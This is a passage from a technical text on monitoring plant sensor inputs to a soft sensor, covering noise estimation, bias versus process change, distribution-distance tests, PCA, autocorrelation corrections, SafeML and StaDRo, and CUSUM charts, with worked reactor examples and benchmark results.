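The sizes of the nine differences are 0.09, 0.12, 0.07, 0.11, 0.14, 0.08, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.10. Their median is 0.10, and dividing by 0.954 gives an estimate of 0.105 °C. If the sixth reading were 84.98 instead of 79.98, two differences would exceed 5 °C, but the median would rise only to 0.11 and the estimate to 0.115. The ordinary standard deviation would rise from 0.10 to 1.57.

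If the reactor warms by 0.01 °C per second, every difference shifts by only 0.01, and in this example the median stays at 0.10. The ordinary standard deviation includes the whole rise, which is 3 °C over 300 readings, and comes to about 0.87 °C even though the noise has not changed. For faster movement, *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series* (2026) uses second differences, $r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}$, which remove any straight-line trend completely. The divisor is then $\sqrt{6}$, because the squared coefficients 1, 4 and 1 sum to 6.

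This estimate is less precise than the ordinary standard deviation. *A posteriori noise estimation in variable data sets* (2017) reports an efficiency of 37% for the MAD on Gaussian data, so the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many readings for the same precision. Using successive differences raises that number slightly because neighbouring differences share a reading. With 100 readings, the standard error is about 13%, compared with 7% for the ordinary standard deviation. Keeping the limit of 0.17 °C from the validation example would require more than 300 readings.

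Both factors also depend on assumptions about the noise. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) found that an estimate of this kind was substantially too low for Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. In theory, the formula gives about 85% of the true level in that case. The estimate is also too low when successive errors are positively correlated, as happens when an instrument smooths its output. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of the true level. The engineers should therefore apply the same formula to the validation recordings, with noise of the same type, and set the limit from the result. Short bursts of noise also barely change the median.

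### Bias or process change

A noise estimate can't show whether the average reading is right. Klymenko proves that for some faults no calculation on one channel can. If the data path works properly, a reading is $q_t + b_t + e_t$, the true temperature plus bias plus noise. Suppose that from some moment $t_0$ either the temperature $q_t$ or the bias $b_t$ rises by an amount $a$. In both cases the reading becomes $q_t + b_t + a + e_t$ with the same noise, so any given sequence of readings is as probable in one case as in the other. No test on these readings can therefore distinguish a bias step from an equal process step better than chance.

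The same proof covers gradual changes, with $a$ replaced by $\beta(t - t_0)$, which grows by $\beta$ with each reading. A drifting sensor and a process trend again give identical readings, provided the process can change that fast.

This condition leads to a test for fast changes. If the process can change by at most $\rho$ per reading, it cannot cause a step larger than $m\rho$ over $m$ readings. For example, if the reactor's temperature can change by at most 0.02 °C per second, which is also the limit for a heated vessel in Klymenko's benchmark, it can change by at most 0.1 °C in five seconds. The software compares medians of five readings, taken five readings apart. It adds a margin of 2.4 times the noise level to the 0.1 °C limit to allow for random error, so it attributes the change to the instrument if the medians differ by more than 0.34 °C.

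The heated vessel's thermometer also has a noise level of 0.1 °C. In this vessel, the software attributed to the instrument 12% of detected bias steps of 0.2 °C, 79% of those of 0.4 °C, and at least 97% of those of 0.5 °C or more. When Klymenko removed the rate limit, the share of bias steps it attributed correctly fell from 99.1% to zero.

For slow changes, the monitor needs a second channel. Let this channel measure how fast the process itself moves, without sharing the bias of the first:

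$$v_t = q_t - q_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

In a tank, for example, flow meters at the inlet and outlet give the rate at which the level should rise. Summing this rate over time gives the expected change in level, which can be subtracted from the level gauge's readings. If the level really changes, both values follow it and the difference stays nearly constant. If the gauge starts drifting at rate $\beta$ at time $t_0$, the difference grows as $\beta(t - t_0)$, while the accumulated error from the flow meters grows only with the square root of time, so the drift eventually becomes visible however small $\beta$ is.

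In the benchmark, the software with one channel correctly attributed 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument. It attributed 176 to the process and one to the data path, and left 28 undetermined. With the second channel, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly.

These drifts were very fast, however, equivalent to 7 to 29 °C per hour on the reactor's thermometer, whereas instruments often drift over weeks. The accumulated rates in the software also decay, with a time constant of about 200 readings, so a steady drift slower than roughly 4.5 °C per hour on this thermometer would never reach the software's threshold, even with a perfect second channel. IOOS warns that automatic real-time checks most likely cannot detect gradual calibration changes.

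### Klymenko's benchmark

The benchmark comes from a single-author preprint from October 2026. Klymenko designed the method, the artificial faults and the scoring, and acknowledges the bias this creates. The code is public, and Klymenko finalized the settings before the main test runs, which used different random seeds from development.

The software calibrates each channel on its first 600 readings. It estimates the noise level from the first 300. During the next 300, its detectors run without raising alarms while it estimates the 99.9th percentile of the outlier and noise statistics. It then sets each threshold 25% above that percentile or at a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Three hundred readings are few for estimating such an extreme percentile. Calibrating on live data is also risky, because a cable that is already picking up interference will make a high noise level look normal.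 Calibrating on the reference data from validation is safer.

Several detectors then run together:

- the range and exact-value checks;
- the Hampel filter, with a further statistical test on the last 31 readings to confirm each outlier;
- a simple tracker that predicts the next reading, with two standard change detectors (CUSUM and EWMA) on its prediction errors;
- the noise estimate over the last 40 differences, which has to reach at least 1.8 times its calibrated value;
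- ADWIN, a method that adjusts its own window length to find lasting changes in the size of the differences;
- the comparison with a second channel, where there is one.

When a detector fires, the software collects evidence over the next 40 readings and then assigns a cause. The table shows a simplified version of the rule, in which the first row that fits determines the cause.

| Evidence | Cause |
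|---|---|
| Missing, out-of-range or replayed readings | Data path |
| Saturated or stuck readings | Instrument |
| Noise still high, level nearly unchanged | Instrument |
| Confirmed outliers, level nearly unchanged | Data path |
| Level changed faster than the process can move | Instrument |
| Level changed and the second channel disagrees | Instrument |
| Level changed and has settled | Process |
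| Level still moving, no second channel | Wait up to 240 readings, then "undetermined" |

The fourth row attributes spikes to the data path by convention. Jombo and colleagues count spikes among sensor faults, and a loose connector at the thermometer can cause one. The benchmark labels every artificial spike as a data-path fault, so software that makes the same assumption scores better.

Klymenko tested the method on three kinds of data. The synthetic data come from simulations of a tank and a heated vessel, with 13 types of process change and fault. For the semi-synthetic data, Klymenko added the same types of change and fault to recordings from eight sensors on a water-circulation rig, taken from the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark (SKAB). The third kind of data contains the disturbances that SKAB's makers created by manipulating the rig's valves and pump.

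| | Synthetic | Recorded signals with added faults | SKAB's own anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2,942 | 2,040 | 33 |
| Detected | 96.3% | 80.8% | 32 of 33 |
| Correct cause among detected events, one channel | 91.2% | 84.5% | No cause labels |
| False alarms per hour | 0.22 | 3.6 | 46 |

On synthetic data, a second channel raised the share of correctly identified causes to 99.0%. The median delay was 3 seconds for detecting an event and 43 seconds for identifying its cause, so if the soft sensor feeds a controller, the alarm must be raised before the diagnosis is ready. Of the 108 missed events, 61 triggered no detector in time, and nearly all of these were slow process changes or drifts. The other 47 began during a decision window opened by an earlier trigger. The noise faults multiplied the noise level by 2.5 to 5 for at least 200 readings, so the results do not cover bursts of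 five readings.

Recorded signals were harder to check for two reasons. Two of the eight channels were quantised, which disabled their exact-value checks. Across all channels, detection of stuck values fell from 99.6% to 62.5%, and detection of replayed segments fell from 99.1% to 63.8%. The recorded process also sometimes changed faster than the declared rate limit, and the software wrongly attributed 24 of 112 detected level shifts to the instrument. It also attributed more than half of the false alarms to the instrument, which in a plant would send technicians to working sensors. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06 per hour on the voltage channel to about 10 per hour on the motor current.

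The rate of 46 false alarms per hour on SKAB appears to cover all eight channels together, while the other two rates are per channel. If so, it amounts to nearly six per channel, against 3.6 with added faults. The software attributed 80 of the 92 false alarms behind this rate to the process, and Klymenko describes these as real level changes that SKAB does not label. An operator would still receive an alarm every 78 seconds on average.

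At that rate, an anomaly lasting several minutes will almost always coincide with some alarm, so detecting 32 of 33 anomalies is weak evidence that the method works. Its median delay of 15 seconds is better evidence, because chance alone would give a longer delay. A simple baseline, which measures how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean of the last 300 readings, detected all 33 anomalies with a median delay of 35 seconds and 11 false alarms per hour. Klymenko concludes that the method alarms too often for unattended use and needs a minimum event duration for each channel.

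### Using redundant sensors

The second channel in the synthetic tests had very little noise and no faults. In a plant, the second channel is more likely to be another thermometer in the same reactor, with its own noise and bias. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the true temperature and leaves the difference between the two biases, plus noise.

*Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) treats each sensor's bias as an unknown constant offset within a known limit, which helps in deciding how much disagreement between sensors is normal. Averaging reduces the noise but not the offset. If the manufacturer guarantees an offset of at most 0.2 °C, two good thermometers can differ by up to 0.4 °C indefinitely. If their averages over 100 readings differ by clearly more than 0.4 °C, at least one is out of specification.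 A third thermometer or a heat balance can show which.

Because the offset is constant, it is also worth checking stored data as a whole. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose position estimates are each within acceptable limits but are impossible together, because one measurement requires a positive calibration error and a later one contradicts it. An analysis of the full recording finds this contradiction, which a monitor with limited memory misses.

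Two identical sensors can share a fault, such as the same deposit building up on both. NOAA therefore considers it ideal to pair sensors that use different technologies and are serviced at different times, but says this is often too expensive. Jombo and colleagues note that extra sensors also make the control system more complex.

Checking a reading against related measurements is cheaper because the plant already has them. NOAA's manual suggests treating a sudden change in one variable as suspect if a related variable does not change as well. In the reactor, a temperature jump with no change in coolant flow would be a reason to check the thermometer. *TSGuard* (2026) sets limits on the difference between neighbouring sensors. It also applies these limits to the values it fills in for missing readings, so that a poor estimate is not accepted as a measurement.

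## Comparing recent data with reference data

Sensor readings can each look plausible even when their distribution has changed. A reactor that used to stay between 79.5 and 80.5 °C may now stay between 80.2 and 80.5 °C, and range, spike and repetition checks will not detect the change. A monitor can detect it by computing how far the distribution of a window of recent readings lies from that of the reference data, and raising an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers have to choose the reference data, the window, the features to compare, the distance measure and the threshold.

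### Reference data, window and features

The reference data should stay fixed. If software refreshes them from last month's readings, a slow drift becomes part of the reference, and after a year the monitor may be comparing the plant with conditions nobody tested.

The reference data have to match the operating mode. Suppose a reactor spends half its time making grade A at 80 °C and half making grade B at 85 °C. A window from grade A then contains only temperatures from the lower half of the pooled reference data, so it looks very unusual even though nothing is wrong. The monitor should read the grade, set-point and plant mode from the control system and compare the window only with reference data from the same mode. It should not infer the mode from the sensors it is checking, because a biased thermometer could then lead it to choose reference data that match the biased readings.

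A window that spans a change of grade needs reference data from recorded changeovers, or the monitor has to skip it. Splitting the reference data by mode leaves less of it for each mode, so engineers can't define the modes too narrowly. If the plant matches no mode, it is outside the validated conditions, and the monitor can raise an alarm without computing a distance.

The length of the window determines how small a change the monitor can detect. Random variation in most distances shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many readings. But a long window dilutes short bursts of noise.

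The choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance. Suppose the reactor's true temperature varies slowly around its set-point with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. With the normal noise of 0.1 °C, the raw readings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.32$ °C. If the noise doubles to the validated limit of 0.2 °C, their standard deviation rises only to 0.36 °C, while that of the differences between successive readings, which the noise estimate already uses, doubles from 0.14 to 0.28 °C. The monitor still needs the raw readings as well, because a sudden shift in level affects only one difference.

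Periodic disturbances are easiest to detect from the power in each frequency band. The software uses a Fourier transform to split a window's variance by frequency, adds up the power in each band and compares the totals with those of reference windows. A sticking valve that makes the temperature swing every 40 seconds adds power near 0.025 Hz, even if the swing is too small to alter the overall distribution much. With one reading a second, the monitor can identify frequencies only up to 0.5 Hz. Faster interference appears at a false, lower frequency unless the instrument filters it out.

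### Measuring the distance

Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of readings at or below $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|, \qquad W = \int |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|\,dx.$$

*LC-SVD-DLinear* (2024) describes the Wasserstein distance as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability mass moved times the distance it moves. For two samples of equal size from one channel, this is the average absolute difference between their values when both samples are sorted and paired in order.

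| | Readings (°C) | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 79.8, 79.9, 80.0, 80.1, 80.2 | | |
| Every reading 0.1 °C higher | 79.9, 80.0, 80.1, 80.2, 80.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 °C |
| One reading 5 °C too high | 79.8, 79.9, 80.0, 80.1, 85.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 °C |

When every reading rises by 0.1 °C, one of the five reference readings lies below 79.85 °C but none of the new ones do, which gives a gap of 0.2. With the single outlier, all five reference readings lie below 83 °C but only four of the new ones do, so the gap is again 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for the outlier because it depends on how far each reading moved.

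A few extreme values therefore barely change the KS distance but can account for almost all of the Wasserstein distance. The KS distance is also more sensitive to a shift of the whole distribution than to a change in its width. For Gaussian readings, $D$ is 0.38 after a shift of one standard deviation but only 0.16 after the standard deviation doubles. The Wasserstein distance has the units of the sensor, so it is easy to interpret, but engineers have to rescale channels before comparing them.

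Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare several channels at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high similarity to two rows of readings that lie close together, such as $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/s}$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are reference rows, $y$ and $y'$ are recent rows, and the bars denote averages over pairs. The result is large if rows resemble their own group more than the other group. MMD can detect changes in correlations, but it depends heavily on the width $s$. If $s$ is much too large, all rows look alike, and if it is much too small, each row resembles only itself.

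The population stability index (PSI) divides the range into bins and compares the share of readings in each:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the share of reference readings in bin $i$ and $p_i$ the share of recent ones. It ignores movement within a bin and reacts strongly to bins that are nearly empty. In small windows it is also large by chance. With ten equally filled bins and plenty of reference data, its average for $n$ unchanged, independent readings is about $9/n$, or 0.18 for 50 readings. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2.

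Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested drift detectors on census data with 14 columns. In a simulated month without any change, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on 29 days with 100 rows and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. MMD raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly every shift that Singh added to a single column, probably because of its default kernel. The KS test detected up to 90% of the days with a shift. The rows were independent random draws, whereas consecutive readings from a plant sensor are often correlated, so 200 readings may still be too few for PSI.

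### Many channels

A test that raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ on each of $K$ independent channels raises at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of independent tests is 40% for 10 channels and 92% for 50. Even at $\alpha = 0.001$, a monitor that checks 50 channels in non-overlapping windows of 100 readings, taken once a second, makes 1,800 tests an hour and raises an average of 1.8 false alarms.

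The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. Limiting the 50 channels to one false alarm a week requires a false-alarm probability of about 3 in a million per test. For independent readings and a large reference set, this raises the KS threshold for a window of 100 readings from 0.14 (at the 5% level) to 0.26. Doubling the noise gives a KS distance of 0.16, which would usually go undetected in windows of fewer than about 250 readings.

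Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the KS test has the same number of alarm days with and without it, at most 0.4 in 30. If the columns were independent, fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should have raised alarms on about half the days. The correction was probably active in both runs, so this experiment does not show how much it helps.

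Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the separate tests with two statistics. The software subtracts each channel's reference mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then finds the direction in which the reference rows vary most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Engineers keep the first $k$ directions $p_1,\dots,p_k$, for example enough to cover 95% of the variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along $p_i$, and $z$ is a new row with scores $t_i = p_i^\top z$, the statistics are

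$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \Big\|z - \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i p_i\Big\|^2.$$

Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far a row of data lies from the centre along the usual directions of variation, while the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far it lies from those directions.

In the reactor, the coolant flow rises and falls with the feed rate. Suppose their correlation in the reference data is 0.98 and engineers keep only the direction in which both flows rise together. The variance is 1.98 along this direction and 0.02 along the other. On normal data, $T^2$ then averages 1 and SPE averages 0.02.

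| Feed rate and coolant flow, in standard deviations from their means | $T^2$ | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| +4 and +4 | 16.2 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

When both flows are at +4, the plant is running at unusually high throughput with the normal ratio of coolant to feed. When one is at +1 and the other at −1, each is well within its range, but SPE is 100 times its normal average because the two no longer move together. Tests on single channels can miss a change in the relationship between channels, even with unlimited data. If the flows became completely unrelated but each kept its own distribution, their KS, Wasserstein and PSI values would stay normal, while the average SPE would rise from 0.02 to 1.

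PCA describes only linear relations, so each operating mode usually needs its own set of directions. The textbook thresholds for $T^2$ and SPE assume Gaussian data, which large plants often do not produce, so it is safer to set thresholds from recordings of normal operation. After an alarm, engineers can use the size of each channel's residual as a hint about which sensor to check. With only two channels, both residuals always have the same size, so engineers need a third related measurement to tell which flow meter is wrong.

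### Autocorrelation

The standard thresholds for two-sample tests assume independent readings. A reactor that is slightly too warm now will still be slightly too warm in a second, so its readings are autocorrelated. Let $\rho$ be the lag-one correlation, which is the correlation between each reading and the next. If the correlation falls to $\rho^2$ after two readings, $\rho^3$ after three and so on, then $n$ readings carry about as much information on the mean as

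$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. For 300 readings with $\rho = 0.9$, this effective sample size is $300 \times 0.1/1.9 \approx 16$. Five minutes of data then determine the mean no better than 16 independent measurements.

Weak correlation reduces the effective sample size much less. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the formula to a KS test on language-model outputs and reports an effective size of 89% of the sample at $\rho = 0.061$.

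The formula applies strictly to the mean, and correlation reduces the precision of other statistics by different amounts. At $\rho = 0.9$, 300 Gaussian readings estimate the share of values below the median about as precisely as 23 independent ones. The KS threshold for 300 independent readings at the 5% level is 0.078, but with these correlated readings, the gap at the median alone exceeds it in more than 40% of windows in which nothing has changed. *Quantitative Analysis of LISA Pathfinder Test Mass Noise* (2011), a study of instruments for a space mission, therefore corrects the KS test with a factor that depends on both the correlations and the significance level.

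Published comparisons of detectors often ignore serial correlation. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial drifting data, RandomRBF, SEA and Sine, and found no serial correlation in any of them. A false-alarm rate measured on such data is a poor guide to the rate on serially correlated readings, such as those from a thermometer.

One remedy is to compare the residuals of a time-series model instead of the readings. The simplest model predicts that each reading will return part of the way towards the mean $\mu$, which leaves the residual

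$$u_t = (r_t - \mu) - \rho\,(r_{t-1} - \mu).$$

If the model fits, the residuals are nearly independent and the standard thresholds apply again. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) provides a way to check this. The test compares averages over pairs of observations close together in time with averages over all pairs, so it can react to both dependence and a change of distribution. Engineers can run it on residuals from normal operation before relying on a standard threshold.

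Using residuals doesn't recover the lost information. With $\rho = 0.9$, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the readings moves the residuals by only 0.1 of that amount after the first reading. The residuals also vary less, so the shift is 0.23 of their own standard deviation. Detecting the shift from 300 residuals is about as hard as detecting it from 16 independent readings. Residuals are much more useful than raw readings for detecting a rise in noise, however.

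Another remedy is the block bootstrap, which builds artificial windows from real stretches of data and so keeps most of the correlation. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether the values of a single autocorrelated series follow a given family of distributions, such as the Gaussian. The method draws overlapping blocks at random with replacement, joins them into a series of the original length, recomputes the KS statistic and repeats this 1,000 times. It also corrects for estimating the distribution's parameters from the same data.

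An input monitor compares two samples, so it needs a simpler version of the procedure. To set a threshold for windows of 300 readings, the software can join six random blocks of 50 readings from the reference data, compute the distance between this artificial window and the full reference data, and repeat. It then sets the threshold so that only the accepted share of these distances exceeds it.

Chandy and colleagues use a block length of $n^{1/3}$, rounded up, but note that the length should ideally depend on the strength of the correlation. For 300 readings, this gives blocks of seven. With $\rho = 0.9$, readings seven seconds apart still have a correlation of 0.48, so these blocks would break up much of the dependence that the method is meant to keep. At 50 seconds apart, the correlation is below 0.01.

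If the plant has long recordings of normal operation, the most direct method is to set the threshold from held-out windows. Engineers use one part of the recordings as reference data, cut the rest into windows, compute the distance for each window and take a high percentile of these distances as the threshold. This needs no formula for the correlation, and it works for KS, Wasserstein, MMD, PSI, $T^2$ and SPE.

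The method needs a lot of data. A monitor that checks a separate window of 300 readings every five minutes makes 2,016 comparisons a week. To get one false alarm a week on average, engineers have to set the threshold at the distance that one normal window in 2,016 exceeds. They need several weeks of normal operation in each mode to estimate that distance even roughly. Using overlapping windows increases the number of comparisons but adds little information.

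### SafeML and StaDRo

A distance above its threshold shows that the data have changed, but operators need to know whether the model's error has changed too. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos et al., 2020) proposes estimating a classifier's accuracy from the distance between its training data and its current inputs. During training, software stores the distribution of each input for each class. During operation, it collects a buffer of inputs and compares their distributions with the stored ones. The system keeps using the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to another method or notifies an operator if it is large.

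The early tests gave mixed results, and the method was least accurate where a warning was most needed. On an artificial dataset called XOR, a simple linear classifier was right in only 51% of cases in its worst test round, but the five main distance measures led to accuracy estimates between 76% and 99%. For four other classifiers, which worked well, the estimates were within nine percentage points of the worst-round accuracy.

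SafeML also did not specify how many inputs to collect or which distance to accept. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, chose the number of inputs with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. They based the distance threshold on test examples that the model had misclassified. Their network was 99.73% accurate on a set of traffic-sign images, which left very few such examples, so they excluded one class of signs to produce more errors. A well-validated soft sensor would likewise produce few errors from which to set a threshold.

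StaDRo applies the SafeML idea to forecasts. Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, proposed these steps:

1. Cut the validation data into windows.
2. Compute the model's error in each window and the Wasserstein distance between that window and the training data.
3. Fit a second-degree curve to the error as a function of distance.
4. Read off the distance at which the curve reaches the largest allowed error.
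5. In operation, divide the distance of the current window by this limit. A ratio above 1 means that the model is no longer considered robust.

This resembles a severity–error curve, except that a single distance takes the place of a separate severity for each fault.

Akram and colleagues tested the method on daily closing prices of several companies' shares, with neural networks that predicted the next day's price. They published detailed results for two shares, using 70-day windows. The distance limits below follow from their published ratios.

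| | Google | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed root-mean-square error | 500 | 8.5 |
| Distance limit | about 1,630 | about 97 |
| Windows below the limit | 8, with errors from 25 to 284 | 10, with errors from 2.2 to 7.2 |
| Windows above the limit | 3, with errors from 620 to 1,287 | 3, with errors from 10.4 to 14.8 |

The method classified all 24 windows correctly, but these appear to be the same windows used to fit the curve, so the table doesn't show how well the curve would perform on new data. Distance was also a poor guide to error below the limit. One JP Morgan window had an error of 7.2 at a distance of 67, while another had an error of 3.3 at a distance of 79.

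Share prices are also an easy test. Google's rose far above those in the training data, which increased both the distance and the network's error. A controlled reactor, by contrast, stays near its set-point for years. The researchers left out series with no shift between training and validation data, so the test cannot measure how often StaDRo would raise false alarms in steady operation. Each model also had only one input, whereas a soft sensor may have dozens.

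In a plant, the same distance can also correspond to very different errors. When the temperature is steady, doubling the thermometer's noise from 0.1 to 0.2 °C gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.08 °C and raises the soft sensor's error to the allowed limit. A real temperature rise of 0.08 °C gives the same distance but does no harm. To use StaDRo here, engineers would need a separate curve for each type of fault, feature and operating mode, which would nearly amount to rebuilding the severity–error curves from validation.

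Later work has not filled the gap. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses of SafeML in network intrusion detection, automated driving, robotics and drone inspection of offshore wind-turbine blades, but none in a process plant. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), setting the threshold is still difficult.

The closest factory test of two-sample distances used photographs. In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023) took 6,131 pictures of parts from a German car maker's press shop and simulated six camera faults, including blur, random noise and wrong exposure. They used neural networks to reduce each picture to a shorter list of numbers, then applied MMD or a KS test with the Bonferroni correction.

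With the KS variant that Jin and colleagues examined most closely, 50 images were enough to detect the random noise, but detecting all six faults took 600. Overexposure was the hardest to detect, and the test still showed no sign of it with 500 images. They left which shifts harm the model to future work. Their test images were a random sample from the same collection as the training images, so they lacked the autocorrelation of live sensor data.

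### Significant changes that do no harm

A statistical test asks whether two distributions differ at all. With enough data the answer is almost always yes, because no plant repeats its past exactly. The 5% threshold of the KS test shrinks with the sample size:

$$D_{5\%} \approx 1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of recent and reference readings.

Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, encountered this with three models that forecast sales for retailers. In one dataset, each sample held 332,000 values, so any KS distance above 0.0033 was significant. On one day in March 2022, the distance between the training-time and current forecasts was 0.065, almost 20 times the threshold, with a p-value below $10^{-16}$. But forecast error stayed stable throughout. In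 the largest dataset, a distance of 0.0005 would have been significant.

They also computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It varied much less than the KS distance and confirmed that the shape had hardly changed. But the study covered less than a month, and none of the three models got worse in that time, so it cannot show whether a larger distance would have warned of a real failure.

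*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) supports the distinction. It counts a shift as harmful only if a model's accuracy on 1,280 test rows falls by more than 4.8 percentage points, since a smaller drop could be due to chance. On the census data that Singh also used, the inputs changed substantially but accuracy went up.

*Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites several studies in which the size of a shift did not consistently predict the loss of performance. For time series, it cites one comparison across datasets in which the Wasserstein distance had a correlation above 0.60 with the error of large pretrained forecasting models. This gives some support to StaDRo's premise, but the paper points out that a correlation across datasets does not establish that distance can rank the operating states of one plant by how much they reduce performance.

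Detectors that use the model's errors can also raise alarms for harmless changes. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several of them to raise no false alarms on unchanged data, where possible. They still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed and retraining was unnecessary. The paper's own monitor made no mistakes in ten runs, but the test data included SEA streams, which *CaDrift* found to have no serial correlation.

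Some researchers test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its level under nominal conditions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect a rise in error without true values, while controlling the false-alarm rate. This requires an estimate of the error, which an input monitor does not have.

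Engineers can account for model error when they set an input monitor's threshold for the distance between recent and reference data. For each feature, the threshold should lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the distance that normal windows exceed only as often as the accepted false-alarm rate permits. The upper bound is the distance at which the model reaches its allowed error, measured on validation recordings with added faults. If the upper bound is smaller than the lower bound, no threshold can meet both limits, and the engineers have to choose a longer window or a different feature.

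For the wandering reactor, noise at the validated limit of 0.2 °C produces a KS distance of 0.03 in the raw readings. In a five-minute window of 300 readings, the threshold at the 5% level would be 0.08 even if the readings were independent, so this fault cannot be detected from the raw readings in that time. The same noise produces a distance of 0.16 in the differences between successive readings.

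## Detecting a change as readings arrive

A monitor that compares separate windows of 300 readings produces one result every five minutes. A detector that updates after every reading can react sooner, but it must account for how often it checks.

Testing one channel repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many channels does. Suppose the software averages all the reactor's readings since midnight and tests the average at the 5% level after every new reading. Even if the readings are independent and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 readings, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it keeps rising towards 100%. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) describes the same problem for repeated tests of a model's quality and expects a correction such as Bonferroni's to be more cautious than necessary. Bonferroni's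 correction also divides the significance level by the number of tests, which isn't fixed for a monitor that runs for years.

Sequential methods set the threshold for the whole run of tests. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) describes two ways to do this. One controls the average run length, which is the mean number of readings until a detector fires. It should be long while the data are unchanged and short after a change. The other controls the probability of any false alarm during the monitoring period. If that period has no end, a detector with a constant threshold is certain to fire eventually, so controlling this probability requires a threshold that rises with time.

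### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. It adds up small deviations in the same direction until their total is too large to be chance. Let $\mu_0$ be the normal mean, $\sigma_0$ the normal standard deviation and $z_t = (r_t - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$. The two-sided version keeps one sum for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - z_t - k).$$

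Both sums start at zero, and the detector fires when either exceeds the limit $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sums back towards zero while the data are normal.

Suppose the reactor is steady at 80 °C, the noise level is 0.1 °C, and the thermometer starts to read 0.15 °C too high at the fourth reading. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the sums change as follows.

| Reading | °C | $z_t$ | $C^+_t$ | $C^-_t$ |
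|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.92 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 80.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 80.22 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 80.06 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 80.19 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 80.02 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 80.14 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 80.17 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 0 |

The detector fires at the tenth reading, which is the seventh with the bias. No reading is more than 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so an outlier check at three standard deviations would have flagged none of them.

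Engineers usually set $k$ to half the smallest shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. They then choose $h$ from tables of average run lengths. SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes such tables for independent Gaussian data. These are some of its values for two-sided charts:

| $k$ | $h$ | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
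| 0.5 | 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
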